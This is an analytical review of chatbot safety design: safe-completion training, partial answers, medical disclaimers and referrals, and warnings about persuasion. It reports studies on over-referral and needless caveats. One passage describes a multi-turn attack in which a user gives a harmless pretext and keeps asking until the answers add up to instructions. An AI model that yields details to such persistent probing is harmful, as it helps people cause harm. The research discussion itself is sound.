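This is lower than the cost of either allowing or blocking when the odds of harm, *p*/(1 − *p*), lie between *kB*/(*eH*) and (1 − *k*)*B*/((1 − *e*)*H*). The first limit is below the second only if

*e* > *k*.

A partial answer is the best choice at some level of risk whenever it removes a larger share of the harm than of the benefit, regardless of the values of *B* and *H*. With *H* = 10 and *B* = 2 as before, an answer that prevents 80% of the harm and takes away 40% of the benefit to harmless users is best when the probability of harm is between about 0.09 and 0.38. The label that prevented a quarter of the harm was best only between 0.08 and 0.19.

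### Training a model to grade its answers

Developers have usually trained chatbots to refuse dangerous requests outright. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that this teaches a model when to refuse, but not what makes an answer unsafe. Their example is a question about the electrical equipment for setting off fireworks from a distance. o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse, answered in full when the question read like a technical exercise but refused when it began with "Tell me how", although the information requested was the same. Such questions are *dual-use*, meaning that people may ask them for harmless or dangerous purposes.

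OpenAI introduced its alternative, *safe-completion training*, with GPT-5 in August 2025. This method focuses on the answer. In the first stage, a reasoning model receives a prompt and OpenAI's policy on that kind of content, then writes its reasoning and an answer. Another model discards the unsafe answers. The new model then trains on the rest without the policy text in the prompt, so it has to learn to recall the policy.

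In these examples, the model responds in one of three ways. It answers harmless questions in full. If the policy restricts a subject without forbidding it, the model gives general guidance but no operational detail. If no part of the request is safe to fulfil, the model declines, briefly explains why and suggests an alternative.

In the second stage, the model answers safety-related prompts and receives a reward for each answer:

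*r* = *h* × *s*.

The safety score, *s*, is 1 for an answer that fully complies with the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for a borderline answer. The helpfulness score, *h*, also runs from 0 to 1. An answer can help directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering a safe alternative or clearly explaining the refusal.

With invented scores for the car question, a full answer might get *h* = 1 and *s* = 0, a flat refusal *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1, and a partial answer *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1. Multiplying the scores gives rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favours the partial answer. But a gain in helpfulness can also outweigh a small loss of safety. If one borderline detail raised *h* to 0.8 and lowered *s* to 0.8, the reward would rise to 0.64 and training would favour including the detail. Whether training favours such details therefore depends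 largely on how sharply the safety score falls for small violations.

OpenAI rewrote its policy on illegal activity, under which models had refused anything that looked too much like a request for instructions. The decision now depends on whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, so a model may describe car thieves' commonly known methods in broad terms. Stated intent still matters. If a user announces a plan to blow up a building, the model refuses to give even general information that the policy would otherwise allow.

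Anthropic had moved in a similar direction by February 2025. Yuan and colleagues cite its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reports that Anthropic favored answers in training that complied with policy and were more helpful.

### Safer, more helpful and milder when wrong

Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic. They first compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training, then compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking was also newer and more capable, so the differences in the second comparison can't all be attributed to its training on partial answers.

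In the controlled comparison, the new training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety on other prompts about the same. Answers to malicious prompts about illegal activity were slightly less safe, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably mild. GPT-5 scored 9 percentage points higher than o3 on safety for dual-use prompts and 10 points higher for malicious ones.

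Helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale in the controlled comparison. The graders scored helpfulness only for answers they had rated safe, and the scale gives 1 to a bare refusal and 2 to an answer that offers only safety advice. A model could therefore gain a whole point by replacing a bare refusal with safety advice, without telling the user anything about how to commit the crime.

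A language model did this grading, which is a weakness because Hu and colleagues found that GPT-5 missed about half the harm in the answers it graded. OpenAI therefore also recruited people to compare answers to 2,000 prompts. Three to five reviewers judged each pair by their own standards of safety, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Model | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful than its rival |
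|---|---|---|
| Experimental model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Experimental model, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. The controlled pair shows a large gain in helpfulness and a small gain in safety. In the cost model, safe-completion training seems mainly to reduce what harmless users lose compared with a refusal, without reducing protection.

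The remaining failures also became less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. On the prompts about illegal activity, the human reviewers rated a third fewer answers clearly unsafe in the controlled comparison, and half as many for GPT-5 as for o3. A possible explanation is that a model that aims for a general answer fails by including one detail too many, while a refusal-trained model that misjudges a prompt answers it in full.

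### How people rate a partial answer

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, studied how users feel about partial answers. They had 480 Americans rate 3,840 pairs of questions and answers. Each participant put two questions to each of four chatbots, one in a harmless role and one in a malicious role. For example, a question about preventing network intrusions might come from an IT specialist or from a hacker who wanted to get past the defences. Half of the answers were complete, and the rest used one of four ways of holding back. These are the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, that the study's regression implies:

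| Answer | Helpful | Transparent | Frustrating | Would use again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.4 | 5.4 | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| Partial compliance | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Redirection to a related topic | 2.6 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.3 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| Flat refusal | 1.7 | 2.7 | 5.2 | 2.5 |

Compared with a full answer, a flat refusal lowered the helpfulness rating by 3.7 points and partial compliance lowered it by 1.4. The penalty for partial compliance was less than half that for flat refusal on all seven measures of how people felt about the answers.

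Zheng and colleagues report that people in malicious roles reacted more negatively to refusals than people in harmless roles. However, their regression has a separate term for whether the answer suited the motive. Adding that term back reverses the result for helpfulness, with a partial answer lowering the rating by about 1.6 points in harmless roles and 1.3 in malicious ones.

The questions, which included "How do vaccines work?" and a request for classic jokes, also gave a chatbot little reason to withhold anything. The ratings therefore mostly measure how people react to vague answers, and are weaker evidence of how they react when a chatbot withholds something dangerous.

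Zheng and colleagues then gave 485 questions to nine language models, all older than GPT-5, with and without a stated motive. The models used partial compliance less often than the other ways of holding back, and it was the rarest of the four when the motive was malicious. This is probably partly because an answer counted as partial compliance only if it contained no open refusal. GPT-5's answer to the fireworks question would probably have counted as redirection, because it declined to give specifications, pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers.

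Training may also discourage partial compliance. Zheng and colleagues tested five *reward models*, which score a chatbot's answers during training, and used GPT-4o as a sixth scorer. Among the ways of withholding a full answer, partial compliance often ranked last, while several scorers ranked flat refusal first for malicious requests. Two reward models, however, ranked a full answer to harmful questions first whatever the motive. Zheng and colleagues think the low scores conflict with what users want. But a low score may be right for an answer that is deliberately vague and presented as complete.

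### Asking again for the details

A user can keep asking for the details that a partial answer leaves out. Yuan and colleagues describe attackers who start with a respectable pretext, such as coursework, and then steer the model from general discussion towards materials and quantities. A partial answer might make this easier than a refusal would, because it gives the attacker the vocabulary for the next question.

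Safe-completion training offers some protection, because each later answer has to meet the same standard whatever the pretext. A refusal-trained model that accepts the pretext may provide all the information at once, as o3 did with the fireworks question. But the safe-completion reward scores one answer at a time, so it could miss a series of answers that are each acceptable but together amount to instructions. Neither team tested users who kept asking. Yuan and colleagues graded single answers to fixed prompts, and participants in the other study saw one prepared answer to each question.

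In the cost model, persistence lowers *e*. Suppose half of the harm a partial answer would have prevented happens anyway, because the users who would cause it get the details through further questions. In the earlier example, *e* then falls from 0.8 to 0.4, which equals *k*, so the partial answer is no longer the best choice at any level of risk. Harmless users can ask further questions too, which lowers *k*, but most of them have less reason to persist.

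### Satisfaction and harm

Neither study measured what users did after reading the answers. OpenAI's reviewers judged from the text how likely an answer was to enable harm, and Zheng and colleagues asked role-playing participants what they thought of the answers. Such opinions can be a poor guide to how a chatbot should respond, since participants preferred full answers even in malicious roles, and a chatbot trained only to satisfy users would answer everything.

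Satisfaction could still affect safety indirectly. Participants were much more willing to keep using a chatbot after a partial answer than after a flat refusal (4.3 versus 2.5). If people switch to a chatbot with weaker safeguards after a refusal, refusals prevent less harm than the cost model assumes. This is speculative, because a role-play rating is weak evidence of what someone would do.

A chatbot company could randomly give either a partial answer or a refusal to users who ask about a restricted subject, then compare how many in each group rephrase the question, press for details or leave. The comparison would not show what users do away from the chatbot, such as whether someone who asked about a drug goes on to take it.

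### Telling the user that something is missing

People who don't know that an answer is incomplete may rely on it too much. Someone who asks about kratom and Xanax and reads only that the effects "depend on the amount" could conclude that a small amount is safe.

In the study by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote the partial answers under instructions not to mention any limits. Participants rated these answers 1.3 points below full answers on compliance, but about as transparent as refusals that gave a reason. People can apparently tell that an answer does less than they asked without realising that the chatbot has deliberately held something back.

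The chatbot could tell users that its answer leaves out some details, but it is unclear how popular partial answers would then remain. Redirection, which openly declines and offers something related, scored 2.6 for helpfulness against 4.0 for partial compliance. Redirections also contained less about the subject, so openness may not explain the lower score. Researchers could test this by showing people the same partial answer with and without a sentence saying that it leaves out some details. OpenAI's human comparisons are mildly encouraging, because reviewers preferred the model with safe-completion training, which learned to decline openly when it could not safely help.

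OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the October 2025 version of its public guide to how its models should behave, lists both refusal and safe completion as responses to some harmful instructions. A model that cannot fulfil an instruction should say so explicitly and try to follow the rest. This rule comes directly after a sentence about requests beyond the model's abilities, so it is less clear whether it covers details that a model withholds for safety.

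The same version commits OpenAI to giving ChatGPT's users "easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information", which limits what a partial answer should leave out. An answer about kratom and Xanax could omit doses, but it should presumably still say that the combination can stop a person's breathing and that someone who has taken it may need an ambulance. OpenAI acknowledged that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, so these rules are only a rough guide to what ChatGPT does.

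OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. It organises the guidance around five values, including minimising harm and being honest and transparent, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty covers what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. A deliberately vague answer that passes for a complete one would be hard to reconcile with this value.

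Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that the five values often conflict and that they remain rules of action, whereas Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasises character and virtue. Under Anthropic's approach, a model would have to use its understanding of honesty to judge whether an omission misleads the user. A chatbot that answers in part can be honest and still prevent harm, because it can withhold the doses and tell the user that it has done so.

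## Disclaimers and referrals in AI answers

A chatbot that omits doses from an answer about kratom and Xanax may also say that it is not a doctor, or tell the user to call one. A *disclaimer* is a statement about the limits of an AI answer, such as "this is not medical advice", placed in or beside the answer. A *referral* is advice to consult a professional or a service. Disclaimers resemble sensitivity warnings, and referrals are handling instructions.

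### How often models add them

Medical disclaimers have almost vanished from some newer models. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested 17 language models on 500 common medical questions in early 2025. The only model from 2022, GPT-3.5 Turbo, added a disclaimer to 26.3% of its answers, while the models from 2025 averaged 0.97%. Among models that interpret medical images, the reported rate fell from 19.6% for those released in 2023 to 1.05% for those released in 2025.

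Disclaimers in text answers also declined within a single company, OpenAI. GPT-4 added them to 16.5% of answers, GPT-4 Turbo to 14.7% and GPT-4.5 to none. The image figure is less reliable. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four image models from 2025, added disclaimers for 27% of mammograms, 69% of chest X-rays and 26% of skin photographs. A simple average across the four models would be about 10%, which is still only half the 2023 rate.

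Answers about medication safety and drug interactions had the fewest disclaimers. None of the four text models from 2025 added one to any answer in this category, which would include a question about kratom and Xanax.

Later studies, by contrast, found referrals in most answers. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, sent 41 models 19 descriptions of mental health cases, each written as if by a clinician, a caregiver or the patient, and asked what the models would recommend. Of the 35,055 answers, 85% contained a referral and 11% said that the chatbot was not qualified to give medical advice. Reis (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, found referrals in 97% of the 908 answers that four models gave to real patients' questions.

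| Study | What people asked about | Answers with a disclaimer | Answers with a referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, models from 2025 | Common medical questions from web searches | 0.97% | Not counted |
| Flathers and colleagues | Treatment for a described mental health problem | 11% | 85% |
| Reis | Undiagnosed symptoms | Not counted separately | 97% |

Much of the difference comes from how a disclaimer is defined. Sharma and colleagues counted only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice, so "I suggest you consult your physician" did not count. Under this definition, a model could drop every disclaimer and still send every user to a doctor. In the audit by Flathers and colleagues, OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models referred practically all patients and caregivers to a professional and almost never added a disclaimer.

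How often a model adds disclaimers also depends on the prompt. Both studies tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, which added disclaimers to 81% of its answers to Sharma and colleagues' mental health questions but to only about 13% of its answers to the case descriptions. The two teams detected disclaimers in different ways, so the difference in prompts may not explain the whole gap.

Models also answer differently depending on who seems to be asking. In the audit, 95% of answers to patients and caregivers contained a referral, compared with 66% of answers to clinicians. Patients and caregivers often got a referral instead of detail. When the models mentioned lisdexamfetamine, a drug for binge-eating disorder, 29% of the mentions to clinicians included a dose and 24% included advice to involve a prescriber. For patients and caregivers, the figures were under 2% and 72%. The models could not check anyone's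 profession, so a patient who wrote in medical shorthand would probably have got the kind of answer given to clinicians.

Disclaimers depend even more on the choice of model. Twenty-one of the 41 models added them to fewer than 2% of answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus added them to 91%. Newer models don't always add fewer. Grok 3 gave no disclaimers in the earlier study, but Grok 4.3 gave them to more than half of the patients and caregivers in the audit.

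The 85% figure for referrals is probably somewhat high. A language model did the counting, and on a test set of 200 answers it found referrals in 85%, while human coders found them in 74%. The coders agreed with each other on only 77% of answers when looking for referrals, compared with 93% for disclaimers, so people differ over what counts as sending someone to a professional.

### Do referrals follow urgency?

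A referral is more useful if the chatbot reserves its strongest wording for emergencies. A doctor and a psychologist sorted 227 patient questions by urgency for the study by Reis, and GPT-4o rated four models' answers on a five-step scale. The steps were no disclaimer or referral, a general disclaimer, advice to see a doctor if symptoms persist, an explicit referral, and an urgent referral. All four models gave stronger advice for more urgent questions.

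Only four of the 160 answers to high-urgency questions lacked an explicit referral. Over-referral was much more common. The published counts imply that at least 57% of answers to low-urgency questions explicitly referred the patient to a professional, although the human raters thought online advice was enough as a first step.

The scale records only the strongest statement in each answer, so the results omit a disclaimer when the same answer contains a referral. The scale measures the strength of the referral, not whether the medical advice was correct.

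### What the developers ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic both discourage unnecessary caveats. Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a disclaimer on a medical, legal or financial subject should be concise, state the assistant's limits clearly and recommend a professional when appropriate. As a rule of thumb, a model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. Anthropic's constitution for Claude lists needless caveats as one failing of over-cautious models. Users may ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal struggles, as long as there are no signs of risk.

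The models mostly follow these rules on disclaimers. In the audit, at most 5% of answers from Anthropic's models included a statement that the model was not qualified, as did at most 1% of answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 models. Their referrals are harder to reconcile with the rules. The same Anthropic models referred 86% to 99% of patients to a professional, depending on the model, and the OpenAI models referred practically all of them. Referring so many patients may be appropriate for the audit's cases, most of which were serious enough for treatment to be a reasonable option. It is less clearly appropriate for the low-urgency questions in Reis's study, which included models from both companies.

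Researchers in all three studies accessed the models through programming interfaces. Rates may differ in the consumer apps, which add their own instructions and notices.

OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a caveat belongs in an answer if it should change what the user does. Developers would need to know which caveats change behaviour to apply this rule, but there is little good evidence about that.

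### Do disclaimers change how far people rely on an answer?

A user who takes a disclaimer seriously must take several more steps before it prevents any harm. TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* describes a June 2026 research review that distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it, checking it successfully and changing what one does. Most of the reviewed studies measured how much people relied on AI, and few directly measured doubt or checking.

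People can easily doubt a claim and still accept it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a study in which 77 people worked with a chatbot that gave them plausible misinformation. Those who relied on it too much tended to copy whole paragraphs, and sometimes hesitated over a false claim but accepted it anyway. In those cases, a disclaimer that only made them hesitate would not have helped.

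*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) is the most direct test of an ordinary disclaimer. The researchers asked 400 Americans to answer two logic questions from the American law school entrance exam and to count the beans or sweets in two photographs of jars. Participants answered each question, read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Half of the advice on the logic questions was deliberately wrong. After every piece of advice, one group saw a sentence that began "Remember to verify this information".

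When wrong advice on the logic questions conflicted with people's own answers, 56% switched to the advice without a disclaimer and 44% switched with one. People followed correct advice slightly more often with the disclaimer (71% against 66%), but that difference could easily be chance. If harm is proportional to the amount of wrong advice people follow, the label effect is about 0.21, which is above the break-even of 0.12 in the earlier invented example.

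On the counting questions, the disclaimer made people move less towards the advice but didn't make them reliably better at telling good advice from bad. A disclaimer that lowers trust equally in every answer prevents some errors and causes others.

The result for logic is also fragile. Bo and colleagues compared each of three interventions with plain advice, once on the logic questions and at three thresholds on the counting questions, for a total of 12 tests of whether people relied on the advice more appropriately. Only the disclaimer's effect on logic was statistically significant, and one such result in 12 could be due to chance. Participants had also committed to their own answer before they read the advice, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a drug usually has no answer to fall back on.

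#### Surveys about medical advice

Evidence on medical disclaimers is weaker. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 short conversations about problems such as chest pain and heartburn. The share who said they would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89% across the seven answers with a disclaimer, and varied about as widely across the eight without one.

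The survey can't isolate the disclaimer's effect, because the answers also differed in accuracy, tone and the seriousness of the symptoms. In one example, the chatbot told a user to ignore heartburn because it was never dangerous, then added that this was no substitute for a professional opinion. Of those who read it, 89% wanted a second opinion, but 77% had recognised that the advice was wrong, so many of them would presumably have wanted one even without the disclaimer.

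Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, varied the position of the disclaimer in an exploratory survey in which 52 people gave 378 sets of ratings to 24 short texts about finance, medicine and AI. Position had no significant effect on how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them, which averaged 3.26 out of 5 for a banner at the top and 3.40 for bold text at the end. But people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence 3.12 on average, so the question evidently did not measure the disclaimer's influence.

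Todkar also describes a "transparency paradox", in which a disclaimer makes an AI system seem honest and therefore more trustworthy. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is written comments from some participants. Confirming it would require an experiment in which trust was higher with the disclaimer than without it.

Earlier findings also conflict. *Always Check Important Information!* reports three experiments on how disclaimers affect the way people perceive AI-written scientific text. Reis cites it as evidence that disclaimers alone may have minimal impact. He contrasts it with an exploratory 2021 experiment in which people who heard a disclaimer from a conversational assistant were more likely to contact a health professional.

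#### What users type next

Studies of real conversations avoid some problems of surveys because users have their own reasons for asking. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 368,644 replies to chatbot answers that contained a claim or recommendation the user could check. They sorted the replies by whether the user accepted the answer, checked it (for example, by asking for a source) or challenged it. The ratio of checking to accepting was 1.47 times as high after answers with a disclaimer as after other answers, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 1.67 times as high.

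If users normally checked ten answers for every 70 they accepted, they would check about 15 for every 70 when the answers had a disclaimer. The difference is substantial, but the disclaimer may not be the cause, because chatbots tend to add disclaimers to answers that are uncertain, incomplete or on sensitive subjects, which users might question anyway. Partial and full refusals had even higher ratios (1.83 and 2.09), probably because people object when they don't get what they asked for. Biswas and Lin accounted for topic, model and answer length, but could not rule out such explanations.

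"Checking" here means asking the same chatbot, which may repeat its mistake. A user who called a pharmacist without telling the chatbot and then moved on to another question would count as having accepted the answer.

### Warnings about persuasion

The strongest experimental results come from warnings that a chatbot may have been instructed to persuade its users. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans gave their views on a political subject and then talked with a chatbot instructed to change those views. Before the conversation, some read a general warning that language models can follow instructions to persuade or manipulate and may present only one side of an issue.

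Warnings reduced the change in attitudes by 48.1%, with a 95% interval from 36.8% to 59.5%. The average reduction was only 2.1 points on a 100-point scale, because the chatbots did not change most people's attitudes very much to begin with.

In the second experiment, one group also learned which side the chatbot would argue. The general warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points and the specific warning by 3.5. This difference could easily be due to chance, but each estimate has a margin of error of more than three points either way, so the experiment could have missed a moderate advantage for the specific warning. Naming the side may have added little to the general warning, since a chatbot's position becomes obvious within a few messages.

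Participants' trust in generative AI fell by only 0.8 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant. This suggests that the warning made people more careful in that conversation without making them distrust AI in general. However, every chatbot in these experiments was trying to persuade, so warned participants were right to resist. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether the same warning would make people resist a chatbot that gave them accurate information.

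*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an experiment in which people chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every case. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share choosing it by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. The chatbot had just as much influence when the researchers presented it as a bank's tool and disclosed the bank's interest.

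The two results may differ because of the wording. Orchinik and Rand told people that the chatbot might select its evidence, whereas someone who learns that a bank has an interest must work out what this implies for the advice. The subjects also differ, since people often already have opinions about politics but rarely about two invented funds. Researchers could test whether the wording matters by showing the political warning to users of the financial chatbot.

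### Warning fatigue

In most experiments, people see a warning a few times in one sitting, but regular users of a chatbot may see the same one hundreds of times. *Warning fatigue* is the tendency to pay less attention to a warning after seeing it repeatedly, especially if nothing bad followed.

Web browsers provide the best field data. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, analysed more than 25 million full-page security warnings that people saw in Firefox and Chrome. This is how often users clicked through them:

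| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7% | 23% |
| Phishing | 9% | 18% |
| Certificate error | 33% | 70% |

A certificate error means the browser can't confirm a website's identity. At the time, the usual cause was a careless website owner, so most of these warnings were false alarms. Malware and phishing warnings were much more likely to be right, and people obeyed them most of the time, so they had evidently not stopped paying attention to browser warnings in general.

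The gap between the browsers is also consistent with warning fatigue. Firefox remembered by default that a user had accepted a site's certificate, while Chrome repeated the warning on later visits. But Firefox also required more clicks to continue, which could have discouraged people even without fatigue.

A caveat on every chatbot answer is more like the certificate warning than the malware warning, because it appears on good and bad answers alike and usually nothing goes wrong. It is also easier to ignore, because the user doesn't have to click past it. Bo and colleagues acknowledge this problem and expect a fixed disclaimer to work best for new users or in tools that people use only occasionally. If their effect of 0.21 faded by 5% with each exposure (an invented rate), it would fall below the break-even of 0.12 after 11 answers.

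Even an attentive reader learns nothing about a particular answer from a caveat that appears on every answer. Suppose 50 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers are seriously wrong. If all 1,000 carry the caveat, each still has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the chatbot instead marks only 100 answers, including 25 of the wrong ones, a marked answer has a 25% chance of being wrong, which is a good reason to check it. The other 25 errors are among the 900 unmarked answers, where the risk is just under 3%. Users might trust the unmarked answers too much, as readers did with unlabelled headlines.

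Selective caveats therefore work only if the model can recognise its weaker answers. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested this with ten fictional eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, the share of answers to a case that carried a disclaimer was almost uncorrelated with the share that were potentially harmful. Those disclaimers would have given users little help in spotting bad advice, though ten cases are too few to settle the matter.

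Sharma and colleagues found that image models with higher diagnostic accuracy gave fewer disclaimers. This pattern doesn't help users choose between models, because most people use only one or two and never see the comparison. They need to know which of their own model's answers to doubt.

Users may be less likely to start ignoring specific caveats than standard disclaimers, because the content of specific caveats changes with the answer. In the audit by Flathers and colleagues, 541 of the models' answers mentioned a benzodiazepine (the class of sedative that includes Xanax) for generalised anxiety, and 539 of these warned about dependence, set a time limit or explained that the drug was not a first choice. A user can act on such a caveat without consulting anyone. Nobody seems to have tested whether specific caveats hold people's attention longer than standard disclaimers.

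Repeating a disclaimer may also cause harm beyond lost attention. Some policies require companion chatbots to remind users regularly that the chatbot is not human. Medical Xpress' *Evidence suggests chatbot disclaimers may backfire, strengthening emotional bonds* (2026) describes an opinion article arguing that these reminders could deepen the distress of people who are already isolated. The opinion article includes no test of the reminders.

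### When a referral is worth giving

A patient who follows a referral spends time and perhaps money on an appointment that someone else could have used. Reis raises the possibility that cautious referrals could overburden health services.

The cost model can include this. Let *s* be the share of users who follow the referral, *a* the share of harm that a visit prevents for those who go, and *d* the cost of a visit. The label effect is then *sa*, and the average cost per user is *sd*, ignoring the time it takes to read the sentence. The referral is better than the same answer without one when *psaH* is greater than *sd*. The *s* cancels, which leaves

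*p* > *d*/(*aH*).

With *H* = 10, an invented visit cost of 0.5 and a visit that prevents 80% of the harm, a referral is worthwhile when the probability of harm is above about 6%. If few people follow the referral, its benefit and cost fall in proportion, so the threshold stays the same. This assumes that people at high and low risk are equally likely to go. If worried but healthy people are more likely to go than people in danger, the threshold rises.

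Low compliance matters much more when the alternative is to block the answer. If only a tenth of users follow the referral, it prevents 8% of the harm in this example. The operator should not treat a referral as a safeguard for a dangerous answer without some idea of how many users comply.

None of the 2025 or 2026 studies discussed here randomly varied whether answers included a referral, but related evidence suggests that people may not reliably absorb such advice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* describes a controlled study in which 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios using either a language model or sources of their own choice. On their own, the models chose the right course of action, such as whether to seek care, in 56% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in less than 44%, no better than the control group. Some of the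 models' advice evidently did not affect people's decisions, and the same could be true of a referral.

### Whom the disclaimer protects

A disclaimer may be useful to the company that provides the chatbot even if it has no effect on the user. OpenAI responded to the Nelson lawsuit by saying that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care, which was a point about responsibility. A company can make that point in court whether or not the user noticed or believed the disclaimer. How much legal protection it gives is a separate question, and Reis notes that regulators have not yet settled who is responsible when an AI answer harms a patient.

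*Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* reports that the use of medical disclaimers depended more on the chatbot and the date than on the complaint described. The researchers accept that disclaimers may be necessary to protect companies from liability, but think arbitrary ones are unlikely to improve users' trust or health.

The two purposes also require different designs. A company that wants legal protection has reason to put the same disclaimer on every answer, since it can't predict which one will lead to a lawsuit. To change behaviour, it should use disclaimers sparingly and make them specific. It could do both by keeping a permanent notice beside the chat box and adding caveats to answers only when they matter.

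Liability does not easily explain the decline that Sharma and colleagues measured, because the legal risk presumably did not fall as much. Terms of service and permanent notices may have replaced disclaimers as legal protection, or developers may have trained the disclaimers away because users disliked them. Sharma and colleagues could not tell which design changes were responsible, since the companies don't publish them.

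### The missing outcome studies

No study described here gave some people AI answers with a disclaimer or referral, gave others the same answers without one, and then tracked both groups' health, money or safety. The experiments measured only a second answer to a question, a changed opinion or a choice between invented funds. The medical surveys recorded only what people said they would do.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025) comes closest to testing whether disclaimers affect what people do. Researchers had people talk with a chatbot for 20 minutes and asked them two to three weeks later whether they had followed its advice. People readily followed it, but it did not improve their well-being. The study did not compare answers with and without disclaimers. Another team could add that comparison fairly cheaply, though it would still rely on people's own accounts of what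 they did.

Measuring harm itself would take far more people. If 2% of users came to some harm after following an answer, and a disclaimer prevented 12% of those cases, researchers would need about 50,000 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. A chatbot company has enough users for such a trial, but it would need their consent and a way to learn what happened to them after they closed the app.
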